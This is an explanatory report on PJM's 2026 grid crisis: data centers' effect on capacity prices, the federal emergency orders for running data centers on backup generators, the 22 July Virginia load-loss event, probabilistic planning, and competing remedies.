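In *Why Blocking New Data Centers May Not Fix PJM's Price Crisis*, Brent Nelson of the consultancy Ascend Analytics argues that other growth in demand would eventually have raised capacity costs just as much. He reasons that once a region needs new plants, the capacity price has to reflect the cost of building them, whatever the source of the demand. On this view, data centers only made the increase happen sooner.

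The monitor largely accepts this. According to RTO Insider, it wrote that supply might have become tight eventually, but that the "trajectory was relatively slow" and would have given the market more time to react. So the disagreement is mostly about timing, which is most of what matters to someone paying a bill in 2026, because the increase came years earlier than it otherwise would have. Nelson's point is stronger against the idea that keeping data centers out would make capacity permanently cheap.

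The effects of slow construction and data centers are also difficult to separate. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) found that PJM's plans to change the rules and uncertainty about data center growth both discourage investment in new plants. A company considering a plant that will run for decades has to worry that the demand might not appear.

### Whether large loads can lower average rates

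A large new customer can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else by helping to pay for the grid. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its lines and delivers 100 million megawatt-hours, so the lines cost $10 per megawatt-hour. Data centers then add 20 million megawatt-hours. The average cost falls to $9.17 if serving them adds $100 million a year in spending on lines, but rises to $10.83 if it adds $300 million.

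Kay and colleagues call data centers' effect on fixed costs ambiguous because it depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and how much of the new equipment the data centers pay for. In PJM, the average cost of transmission rose by 6% between the first seven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while total demand rose by about 2%. This doesn't suggest that higher demand is lowering average costs, but transmission owners also spend money replacing old lines, and the cost figure excludes local wires.

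The monitor's calculation doesn't include any saving on power lines, which could offset some of the capacity cost on a household's bill. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would have to save about $10.50 a month on lines to cancel the capacity cost from the first seven months of 2026. That is more than half of what PJM's customers paid for transmission over the same period, so a full offset seems unlikely unless data centers also greatly reduced the average cost of local delivery.

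## Orders to move data centers onto backup generators

PJM did not use its authority to move data centers onto backup generators during the heat wave of early July 2026, despite Green's phrase "forced curtailment". At least one Virginia data center ran diesel generators that week under a paid program. Almost three weeks later, many others switched to backup power without being asked, and the sudden drop in demand disturbed the grid.

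### What the order allowed

The order of 30 June let PJM direct backup generation to run "as a last resort" before declaring a level 3 Energy Emergency Alert, or during one. It took effect at 11:59 that night and was due to expire three days later. PJM asked for an extension to 6 July and received one to 7 July.

The Department of Energy's extension, *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), has the same trigger. It covers standby generators, batteries and other on-site power at data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites. It exempts equipment that serves a critical need, such as generators at hospitals, military sites, 911 call centers, water plants and gas pipelines.

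The reported 50-megawatt threshold comes from PJM's application, as The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* notes. In PJM's *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026), large loads would "include, but not be limited to" sites with a peak of at least 50 megawatts at each connection point. The extension sets no minimum size.

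PJM doesn't contact the data centers itself. It works through the owners of the transmission lines, who pass instructions to local utilities, who deal with the customer. In a regional shortage, PJM notifies the Energy Department when it issues a level 1 alert, then takes its usual emergency steps, up to ordering every available power plant to full output. Before declaring level 3, it adds two more:

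1. It issues a backup-generator warning and tells utilities how many megawatts of large load they may have to disconnect.
2. It issues a backup-generator action, which gives large loads 15 minutes to be ready to run on their own power.

PJM saves voltage reductions until after both steps because it counts the relief they provide toward its fast reserves.

The order sets no payment for running a generator. The department wrote that "rate recovery is available" under Section 202(c) and told affected parties to file any necessary tariff changes with FERC. A data center would probably pay for its own fuel and then have to seek reimbursement. It also couldn't count the generator as capacity, so it would earn nothing for keeping it ready.

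PJM has to call on all its paid demand response before it can use the order, so the order mainly affects data centers that haven't signed up for demand response.

Some data centers might still save money by switching to backup generators. If diesel power costs $300 per megawatt-hour, a 100-megawatt data center would spend $30,000 to supply itself for an hour. Buying the same power at the heat wave's highest hourly price, about $1,870 per megawatt-hour across PJM, would cost $187,000. A data center with a fixed-price contract would not save this money.

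### From a winter storm to seven summer orders

The idea for these orders came from a letter that Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent to grid operators on 22 January 2026, published as the Department of Energy's *Leveraging Backup Generation Facilities During Energy Emergencies*. Wright offered to consider an order even if a grid operator requested one only by phone. He cited the 2021 Texas winter storm, which killed more than 200 people, as an example of the harm a power shortage can cause.

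The first order went to the Texas grid operator two days later, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid* (2026). PJM applied for its own order on 26 January and received it the same day. On 27 January it wrote a procedure for using the order, and on 29 January it explained the procedure to data centers in its *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026).

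PJM then prepared to use the procedure in summer. In April, it asked utilities in *Manual 13 Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure Summer Prep* (2026) how many megawatts of large load could switch to backup generation immediately, within 30 minutes, within an hour, or later. None of those categories matches the 15-minute deadline PJM adopted in June, and PJM doesn't appear to have published the answers. It also scheduled a drill for 19 May. That turned out to be the day of the month's peak, and a real backup-generation order was in force.

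The procedure became firmer between January and June. The January version allowed PJM to move to level 3 once utilities reported trying to reach the data centers. PJM's (2026) summary of the June revision refers to an amount of large load "to be disconnected from utility source power".

The Congressional Research Service counted seven backup-generation orders in summer 2026 but found it unclear how much the generators were used. The American Public Power Association reports that backup generation "was used" in February, when the Department of Energy issued three emergency orders for Florida. That could mean that generators ran, or only that the department authorized their use.

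PJM and the Southwest Power Pool had received six authorizations to move data centers onto backup generators since May, including extensions, according to Hoplamazian's *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*. Both grid operators said they had not used the authority by late July.

### How close PJM came

In PJM's *Request for Extension of Existing Emergency Order No. 202-26-33* (2026), chief operating officer Frederick Bresler wrote that on the evening of 2 July, when the first backup-generator warning was given, PJM was "close to having to trigger" the use of the generators "if certain system contingencies were to have arisen". Contingencies here are failures of particular equipment.

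The Department of Energy left out that condition when it granted the extension, writing that circumstances "nearly compelled" PJM to act. According to Bresler's more informative account, PJM was still supplying everyone but had too little spare power to cover some of the failures it was watching for.

A warning can come before PJM has tried everything else. According to PJM's log, the warning on 2 July came four minutes before the "Deploy All Resources" order, and there was no such order on 3 July.

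Both warnings concerned the security of the transmission network, and it is unclear whether such a problem would have triggered the order. PJM had asked for authority to act in local emergencies, giving Baltimore, Washington and Dominion as an example. But the order refers only to EEA level 3, and under PJM's revised manual, local steps don't trigger an alert. A data center could therefore have argued that a shortage in one area didn't meet the condition, although PJM could have replied that it was about to cut off ordinary customers, which is the situation level 3 is meant for.

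### Why diesel generators ran in Ashburn

On 3 July, dark smoke rose from a Digital Realty data center in Ashburn, Virginia. The company told Business Insider that it had turned on its generators as part of a PJM program to reduce demand at peak times (*Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center*, 2026). PJM called on demand response customers across its region that day, including those in Dominion's territory, which supports the company's account. The generators therefore appear to have run under paid demand response, not under the federal order or a separate request from the local utility.

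Business Insider reported that other large customers ran diesel generators too. It's less clear whether they were also in the program or decided on their own.

Data centers make up around 5% of participants in PJM's demand response programs. If they also provided 5% of the cuts, they would account for about 250 of the 5,037 megawatts of cuts PJM expected on 3 July, or 2% of the data center load it had forecast for the summer.

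In July 2026, data centers could end up on backup power in three ways:

| Cause | Who decides | Payment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup-generation order | PJM, through utilities | None set in advance | Two warnings, but no use |
| Demand response | PJM, once the customer has signed up | Agreed in advance | At least one data center ran generators on 3 July |
| Automatic protection | The data center's own equipment | None | About 3,800 megawatts left the grid on 22 July |

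### The case for the orders

If PJM had to cut 1,000 megawatts of residential demand, about 333,000 homes would lose power, including their air conditioning, assuming 3 kilowatts per home. Data centers with working generators could reduce grid demand by the same amount and keep operating. PJM gave this as its reason for requesting the order, writing that the order could help avoid cuts to homes.

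Ari Peskoe of Harvard, who co-wrote the 2019 paper arguing that federal emergency powers over energy are narrow, told Hoplamazian that the orders are "probably a win-win". Data centers may spend money running generators, but they avoid the bad publicity of staying on the grid while homes lose power.

The Department of Energy estimated in January that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation. Wright called leaving it idle "just nuts" and dismissed the pollution rules that restrict its use, E&E News reported in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*.

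The 35 gigawatts is a national total, so it's a poor guide to how much PJM could use on a particular evening. Running generators in the last minutes before a blackout is also much easier to justify than relying on them every summer. Junbo Zhao, an engineering professor at Dartmouth, told Hoplamazian that the generators aren't a long-term solution.

### Exhaust, equipment and legal authority

The main objection is air pollution. The generators are mostly diesel engines built to the federal Tier 2 standard, which is less strict than newer standards, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *PJM Emergency Energy Generation Order Request for Eastern U.S. Heatwave* (2026). The center, which campaigns for environmental protection, warns that emergency orders let these engines run without time limits or the usual environmental safeguards.

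The order restricts operation to the emergency, so "without time limits" overstates what it allows. Owners must still monitor and report emissions as far as feasible. If PJM had used the generators throughout both warnings, they would have run for a little over five hours in total.

Many backup generators could run at once in the same few communities, on days when people are already suffering from the heat. Hoplamazian reports that emissions during these emergencies don't count toward a site's limits. People living nearby also breathe the exhaust when generators run for paid demand response. Elena Schlossberg, an activist in northern Virginia, told Business Insider that the practice risked "normalizing" diesel as a way to protect the grid.

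The Center for Progressive Reform points out that some states, including Maryland, don't put backup generators through the full review that a power plant needs, partly because they expect the generators to run rarely. It argues that states may have to reconsider that assumption if PJM requests an order for every hot spell and eventually uses one.

The generators could also fail. Owners normally run them only for tests and power outages, and long runs increase the chance of a breakdown or fuel shortage. A data center that has left the grid during an emergency may then have no other source of power. The risk is lower for three hours on a summer evening than for several days in a winter storm.

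There is also some doubt about whether the federal government can order a customer to switch to backup generators. The Congressional Research Service calls this a "seemingly novel" use of Section 202(c), and state governments normally regulate service to retail customers. But Section 202(c) does cover "generation", which gives the Energy Department a reasonable argument for directing the generators themselves.

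Disconnecting a customer that refuses is harder to justify on that basis. In January, PJM told data centers that running their generators was "a requirement", but it also said that utilities would have to follow the law and might need to align their emergency procedures with state rules. A refusal would test how much authority PJM and the utilities have.

### The disconnection of 22 July

At 7:56 a.m. on Wednesday, 22 July, part of a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia came loose and caused a short circuit. Wharton (2026) told a PJM committee in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* that the line's protection worked properly. According to Dominion's preliminary findings, presented at the same meeting, the line failed because incorrectly tightened bolts caused overheating.

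Circuit breakers cut off the fault within two or three cycles of the current, at most about a twentieth of a second. They then switched the line back on several times, as breakers normally do because many faults clear by themselves. This one didn't, so each attempt caused another short circuit.

Data centers have equipment that detects such disturbances and switches the computers to batteries while the generators start. POWER Magazine points out that this looks like a success from inside the building, because the computers keep working. On 22 July, many data centers switched to batteries at almost the same time.

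Demand fell by about 2,970 megawatts, then by another 1,099 megawatts roughly a minute later. PJM attributes the second drop to high voltage caused by the first. Dominion's timeline suggests that the breakers may also have contributed, because the second drop came ten seconds after their last attempt to restore the line.

The two waves add up to slightly more than the net drop in demand. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 megawatts to 96,205, or 3.8%. Early reports put the drop at "about 3%", based on a preliminary figure of just over 3 gigawatts. In Dominion's territory, demand fell by 3,869 megawatts, or 22%. Similar events in July 2024 and February 2025 each removed about 1,500 megawatts.

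The customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs the PJM committee that reviewed the event, said the data centers should have stayed connected during such a routine fault and were "too sensitive" to changes in voltage.

The event also gives some evidence of how useful a backup-generation order could be. About 3,800 megawatts of data center load switched to backup power within two minutes, well within the 15 minutes PJM allows. That is more than 60% of the demand response PJM expected on 2 July. But the event doesn't show that the same data centers could run on backup power for a whole evening.

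### Why a sudden loss of demand is dangerous

When a data center switches to batteries, power plants can't reduce their output as quickly as demand falls, so the frequency of the current rises. On 22 July it rose from about 60 cycles a second to 60.092. Flows from PJM to neighboring grids increased by about 3,200 megawatts in 30 seconds, according to Wharton.

That was a small change in frequency, and PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes by reducing generation. A much larger loss of demand could push the frequency high enough for power plants to disconnect, which could turn the surplus of power into a shortage.

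Voltage is a more local problem. Utilities use capacitors to keep voltage up when demand is heavy. If the demand suddenly disappears, they can push the voltage too high, which can damage equipment or make more customers disconnect. On 22 July some capacitors switched off automatically, and operators connected devices called reactors to bring the voltage down.

The demand can also be dangerous when it returns. If 3,800 megawatts of demand had left the grid on 2 July and returned within minutes, serving it could have used about three-quarters of the 5,091 megawatts of operating reserves reported that day.

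A planned switch to backup generators carries less risk than an unplanned one because PJM knows roughly how much demand will drop and can adjust generation to match. PJM would still have to avoid switching thousands of megawatts within the same few seconds.

PJM has faced a similar problem with wind and solar plants, whose electronics used to disconnect during minor disturbances. It approved voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019. NERC's mandatory standards do not yet apply to data centers. On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to submit the first standards for data centers by 31 December 2026. They will cover connection requirements and the data that grid planners need, but not which disturbances data centers must stay connected through. PJM does not expect rules on that until 2027.

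## Better planning and the rival remedies

In a POWER Magazine commentary, Green concludes that utilities should plan with probabilities instead of picking one forecast and adding a margin. This would probably help them choose better investments, but it would not have prevented the July emergency orders for PJM. PJM already sets its reserve target with a probabilistic study, and the record peak was within the range it had prepared for.

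### What Green proposes

Green calls the old method deterministic planning. It works when demand grows slowly and predictably, but its assumptions now go out of date faster than planners can revise them. Green's alternative has four elements:

1. Planners use ranges as inputs. They give probabilities for demand, weather, plant failures, market prices and customers' own solar panels and batteries. Demand is as likely to exceed a "P50" forecast as to fall short of it, and has a one in ten chance of exceeding a "P90" forecast.
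2. They model all 8,760 hours of the year on a realistic version of the grid, not just the hour of highest demand.
3. They test each possible investment against many futures and start with those that do well in most of them.
4. They keep the model up to date and let regulators question its assumptions.

Green thinks a utility can build the baseline in 90 days from data it already has, such as smart-meter records, and build the collection of futures within a year. Regulators have reason to want better evidence, because utilities requested $9.2 billion in rate increases in the second quarter of 2026, up 26% from a year earlier, according to PowerLines, a nonprofit Green cites. But Green warns that some utilities build a sophisticated model and keep making spending decisions the old way.

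### A worked example

Suppose ten 100-megawatt plants serve 800 megawatts of demand. The margin is 25%, which sounds comfortable. Each plant is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others, so supply falls short whenever three or more are out at once. The chance that exactly *k* plants are out is:

P(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(10 − *k*)

Here C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* plants from ten. The formula gives 34.9% for no plants out, 38.7% for one and 19.4% for two. These add up to 93%, so supply falls short 7% of the time.

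If demand is 900 megawatts, two missing plants are enough to cause a shortfall, and the chance of a shortage rises to 26.4%. If demand is equally likely to be 800 or 900 megawatts, the chance is the average of the two, or about 17%. A planner who considered only the 800-megawatt forecast would miss more than half of the risk.

The same method can compare investments:

| Option | Shortage at 800 MW | Shortage at 900 MW | If both are equally likely |
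|---|---|---|---|
| Ten plants | 7.0% | 26.4% | 16.7% |
| An eleventh plant of the same kind | 1.9% | 9.0% | 5.4% |
| Customers who always cut 100 MW when asked | 1.3% | 7.0% | 4.1% |

In this example, the demand cut does slightly better than the plant because it never fails. Real customers are less dependable, as PJM found in summer 2025.

Plants also tend to fail together in extreme weather. If each plant has an 8% chance of being unavailable on nine days out of ten and a 28% chance on the tenth, when the weather is extreme, the average is still 10%. But the overall chance of a shortage at 800 megawatts rises from 7% to about 9%, and on the day of extreme weather it is 56%.

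It also matters that planning studies cover every hour of the year. Suppose demand is 800 megawatts for 100 hours a year and 600 megawatts for the other 8,660. If supply falls short for 7 of the peak hours and 0.16% of the rest, or about 14 hours, a study of the peak alone would miss two-thirds of the shortage. PJM's tight week in May 2026 was a real example of this problem.

The results are only as accurate as the probabilities used. If the chance of 900-megawatt demand is one in five instead of one in two, the 17% falls to 11%.

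### How PJM already plans

PJM uses a probabilistic study to find the reserve margin that meets its one-day-in-ten-years standard, though it still expresses the target as a margin on top of a forecast, as the old method did.

FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions Subject to Condition* (2024) accepted changes to how PJM models this risk. The American Public Power Association reported that the new method covers thermal plants, such as those burning coal or gas, and allows for many of them failing at once in extreme conditions. PJM also forecasts one-in-ten-year demand, which is the same kind of estimate as Green's P90.

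So the premise that the industry plans with one forecast and a margin is wrong for PJM's reserves, but it may be more accurate for individual utilities, which plan local lines and substations. Aidan Tuohy of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit research organization, said in Axios' *The grid's climate stress test* that utilities are moving from planning for a single peak hour to planning for long periods of extreme heat. That suggests many planned for the single hour until recently.

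Green's method could help most when it is uncertain how many data centers companies will build. PJM at first wanted to buy 6,800 megawatts of extra supply in a special procurement, mainly for data centers. By early November 2026, the amount could be as low as 630 megawatts because utilities had lowered their forecasts, according to Jefferies analysts cited in Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). A target that can fall by 90% in a few months is a good reason to test a purchase against several forecasts. However, data center booms, unlike weather and plant failures, have no long record from which to estimate the odds.

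### Whether it would have changed 2 July

PJM could tell without a better model that a day like 2 July would be difficult, because its own chart from May had shown it. It needed more working plants and more transmission capacity into the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion areas. A utility that adopted Green's method in 2026 could not have built either by July.

If the region's utilities had adopted hour-by-hour grid modeling five or ten years earlier, the most likely benefit would have been in Virginia. Utilities there might have seen which lines would overload as data centers grew, and that meeting demand could be harder in the evening than in the afternoon once solar output fell. They would still have needed permits and money to build anything.

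Good planning wouldn't necessarily eliminate emergency measures either, because a planner who knows the odds might still choose demand response over more plants.

### The rival remedies

Most of the other proposals are meant to add supply, limit demand or change who pays. The table gives a rough judgment of each proposal and its status in mid-November 2026.

| Remedy | Fewer emergency orders? | Lower customer costs? | Status |
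|---|---|---|---|
| Faster approval of new plants | Yes, but not before about 2029 | Eventually, through lower capacity prices | FERC approved a fast track in June |
| PJM's special procurement | Yes, if the supply is in the right place | Only if data centers pay for it | PJM postponed and revised it |
| Curtailing new data centers that bring no supply | Fewer backup-generation orders | Probably | FERC rejected most of the plan in October |
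| New federal rules for large loads | Little direct effect | Yes, mainly for transmission | PJM filed its response on 16 November |
| Batteries and flexible data centers | Yes | Probably | Large-scale batteries in Texas and California; early tests at data centers |
| Keeping old plants open | No, if it takes repeated retention orders | Usually not | Orders continue despite the court ruling |

### More generation

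In June, FERC approved a separate, faster review for large power projects that are nearly ready to build. According to Howland's *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects* (2026), PJM will consider up to ten requests a year for two years, each for a project of at least 250 megawatts that can be running within three years. If PJM accepted 20 projects of the minimum size and developers finished them all, they would add 5,000 megawatts. That is less than the 6,831-megawatt shortfall in the July capacity auction, although some projects will probably be larger.

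Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM's Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026) explains that FERC accepted the plan because it would help with PJM's "imminent" need for more supply. PJM had told FERC that the governors of its states and the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body, also saw the need as urgent (FERC, 2026).

James Richmond argues in POWER Magazine's *Looking for Power in the Wrong Places* that the country has plenty of generation but can't deliver it where and when customers need it. He compares a national summer peak of 759 gigawatts with 1,250 gigawatts of capacity, and recommends that customers generate their own power. Richmond runs e2Companies, so his argument deserves some caution. The comparison is also of little use for judging PJM's supply, because a spare plant in another region can't necessarily serve PJM, and wind and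 solar plants often produce less than their full capacity.

But Richmond is right that delivery matters. A new plant near Washington could reduce the need for emergency orders much more than the same plant in Illinois.

### The special procurement

The special procurement, or "reliability backstop", would let PJM buy new supply outside its normal capacity auction. The *PJM Bulletin*, from the industry group Advanced Energy United, describes a matchmaking period in which data centers and power suppliers could make their own deals, after which PJM would make a central purchase.

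The main dispute was over how much supply PJM should buy and for whom. PJM's staff wanted to buy enough to cover the region's whole projected shortfall. Utilities and the Data Center Coalition wanted PJM to buy only what large customers signed up for, with limits on how far the supply could be from the customer. On 30 June PJM's members backed that version and rejected the other 12, in a vote that did not bind PJM's board.

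The staff's approach would protect the region better if data centers arrived without signing up, but if they didn't arrive, everyone else would pay for the unneeded capacity. Suppose PJM bought 6,800 megawatts at the latest auction price of $325 per megawatt-day, and only 630 were needed. The other 6,170 megawatts would cost about $730 million a year. New plants might need a higher price, since the July auction attracted so few of them.

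Around the start of August, PJM filed a plan with FERC and projected that data center demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038. PJM acknowledged that the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers from other people's costs, according to Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026). This was a serious weakness because PJM couldn't make the states act.

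FERC's chair, the governors and the National Energy Dominance Council pressed for the procurement to start in September. PJM and nearly all its members preferred to wait until after six months of private deals, so that PJM would have to buy only what was still missing. In late September FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase. PJM had been due to start taking offers on 30 September (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026).

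The Energy Department then pressed PJM to track whether each data center opens, shrinks, is delayed or is canceled. This would help "assign costs for new generation to the customers responsible for those investments", the department wrote in a filing quoted in Howland's *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026). It would also reduce double counting of projects in demand forecasts.

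The revised procurement could still lower the chance of emergencies after 2028. The effect would be small at 630 megawatts, but PJM also has less demand to cover if the lower forecasts are right.

### Curtailing data centers that bring no supply

PJM's other plan, "connect and manage", would let new data centers join the grid before there was enough supply for them if they agreed to be the first to lose power in a shortage. In the version PJM supported for most of the spring, PJM would calculate how much large load had no matching supply and give each utility a share to cut. If a utility served 1,000 megawatts of new data centers and they had arranged 600 megawatts of new supply, the utility would have to be ready to cut the other 400.

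PJM left it to the states to require the cuts, because states regulate retail service. Its members voted down all 11 versions on 30 June. By then PJM had switched its support to a register of large loads that states and utilities could use to design their own rules. PJM warned that if states did nothing, households could bear more than their share of both costs and power cuts.

A group of state legislators wanted PJM to cut power to these data centers before it called on ordinary demand response. They worried that otherwise factories and shops that had signed up for a few emergencies a year might have to respond to many more, and some would leave the program.

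PJM nevertheless sent FERC a plan that included curtailment. FERC rejected most of it on 9 October, finding that the curtailment rules intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). The rejected parts included a temporary form of service and rules for data centers that bring their own new capacity.

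*Strike Two* (2026), from the gas-industry site Marcellus Drilling News, reports that FERC kept "two small pieces" of PJM's plan. According to a news item reposted in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), the decision largely leaves it to the states whether to curtail data centers. The decision doesn't prevent a state from making its utilities curtail them, but PJM could end up with different rules in each of its 13 states and Washington, D.C.

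Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to replacing the backup-generation orders. If PJM had standing rules for cutting power to data centers, it would have less need to ask the Energy Secretary for an order before every heat wave. But the plan applied to new data centers, so it would have done little about the roughly 12,000 megawatts that PJM expected in summer 2026. It also wouldn't replace emissions waivers.

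Curtailment could lower capacity costs if PJM stopped buying capacity for customers who had agreed to it. But a small reduction might not change the price. The July auction fell so far short that removing 1,000 megawatts of demand would probably have left the price at its cap.

### FERC's June orders

On 18 June FERC ordered all six of the grid operators it regulates to defend or change their rules for large loads. Patel (2026) reported in *FERC Orders All Six Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Rewrite Large-Load* that the vote was unanimous. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had proposed standard national rules in October 2025, but FERC chose to issue separate orders, which Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) calls a significant departure from its usual practice.

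In its order to PJM, FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the commission suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak of at least 50 megawatts, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. It asked PJM and its transmission owners to justify the lack of rules on several matters:

- how utilities apply for transmission service for these customers, and how PJM studies the requests
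- how much the necessary grid upgrades cost, and who pays if a project changes or fails
- what service is available to customers who can limit their use at difficult times
- what terms apply to power plants built close to a large load

FERC also told PJM to report within 30 days on how it would ensure enough generation for existing and new large loads.

The order's clearest benefit for other customers is a standard agreement to recover the cost of grid upgrades. If a utility spent $90 million on lines for a data center that never opened, the developer would have to pay, rather than the utility's other customers. Consumer advocates from five states objected that FERC had not dealt with how to divide the cost of upgrades to the wider network, according to Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026). This gap is important because many customers use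 those lines and it is harder to tell which of them caused the expense.

Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would impose its own solutions if the grid operators failed to find any (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

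PJM responded on 16 November by proposing to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). The joint review could show that a power plant and a neighboring data center need fewer new lines together than either would alone. That might eventually ease the bottlenecks in Virginia, but the rules won't add supply by themselves.

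### Batteries and flexible data centers

Batteries store power when it is plentiful and release it when it is scarce. They would have suited 2 July well, because PJM needed more power from other sources in the evening as solar output fell. Batteries near Washington or in northern Virginia could also charge overnight, when the lines have more room, and supply the area when the lines are full.

Experience in other states suggests that batteries can help. Axios reports that Texas has met record demand helped by a rapid expansion of batteries, along with better forecasting, winter protection for plants and more demand response. California's grid operator called batteries "invaluable for reliability" after they helped the state avoid rolling blackouts in a record heat wave in 2022. Neither case shows how much batteries would have helped without the other measures.

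The main limit of batteries is how long they can run. PJM kept some customers on reduced demand for eight hours on 2 July. A battery that can supply 1,000 megawatts for four hours could supply only 500 for eight hours. Batteries also earn much of their money on a few extreme days, which makes their income hard to predict. They should still lower prices at the peak.

Flexible data centers could provide similar help without new equipment on the grid. In an EPRI demonstration in Arizona, an AI data center cut its electricity use by 25% for three hours during a simulated peak. If all the data centers PJM expected in summer 2026 could do the same, they would reduce demand by about 3,000 megawatts, or half of the demand response PJM expected on 2 July. If they took turns in three groups, they could reduce demand by 1,000 megawatts for nine hours. But the demonstration tested only one site, and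 many data centers may be unable or unwilling to delay their work.

In December 2025, FERC told PJM to offer several kinds of transmission service to data centers that share a connection with a power plant, including some for data centers that can limit how much power they draw from the grid. PJM has proposed to have them fully in place by June 2029, according to Advanced Energy United. The June 2026 order could extend similar options to data centers without a power plant on site.

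Flexible demand is one of the few remedies that could reduce both emergency orders and costs, because PJM would need less power at the peak and less capacity in reserve. If data centers reduce their demand by delaying computing work instead of running diesel backup generators, they also avoid the exhaust.

### Keeping old plants open

The Energy Department's retention orders are the best-known way to keep old plants open, but PJM has another. When a plant's retirement would overload the local grid, PJM can arrange to pay the owner to keep it open until new transmission is ready. PJM identifies a particular local need for each of these "reliability must-run" plants. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had not done this for Campbell.

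Customers could pay twice for these plants. They pay to keep the plants available, and if PJM's capacity auction leaves them out, customers also pay a higher auction price because supply looks scarcer than it is. Utility Dive reported that environmental and consumer groups, including the Sierra Club and Public Citizen, complained to FERC about this. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions Subject to Condition* (2025) accepted PJM's proposal to count what the plants contribute.

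An old plant in the right place can prevent a local shortage, and keeping it open for a year or two may be cheaper than the alternatives. But a retention order is an emergency order, so issuing more of them would make federal intervention more routine. Some old plants also need emissions waivers to run when the grid is short of power, as Wagner Unit 4 did in Maryland. The cost to customers ranges from trivial for Eddystone to substantial for Campbell.

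Keeping an old plant open can also delay its replacement. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026), issued in January, approved a separate process for transferring a retiring plant's connection rights to a new plant. This lets a developer reuse the old plant's grid connection, but a plant that stays open usually still needs it.
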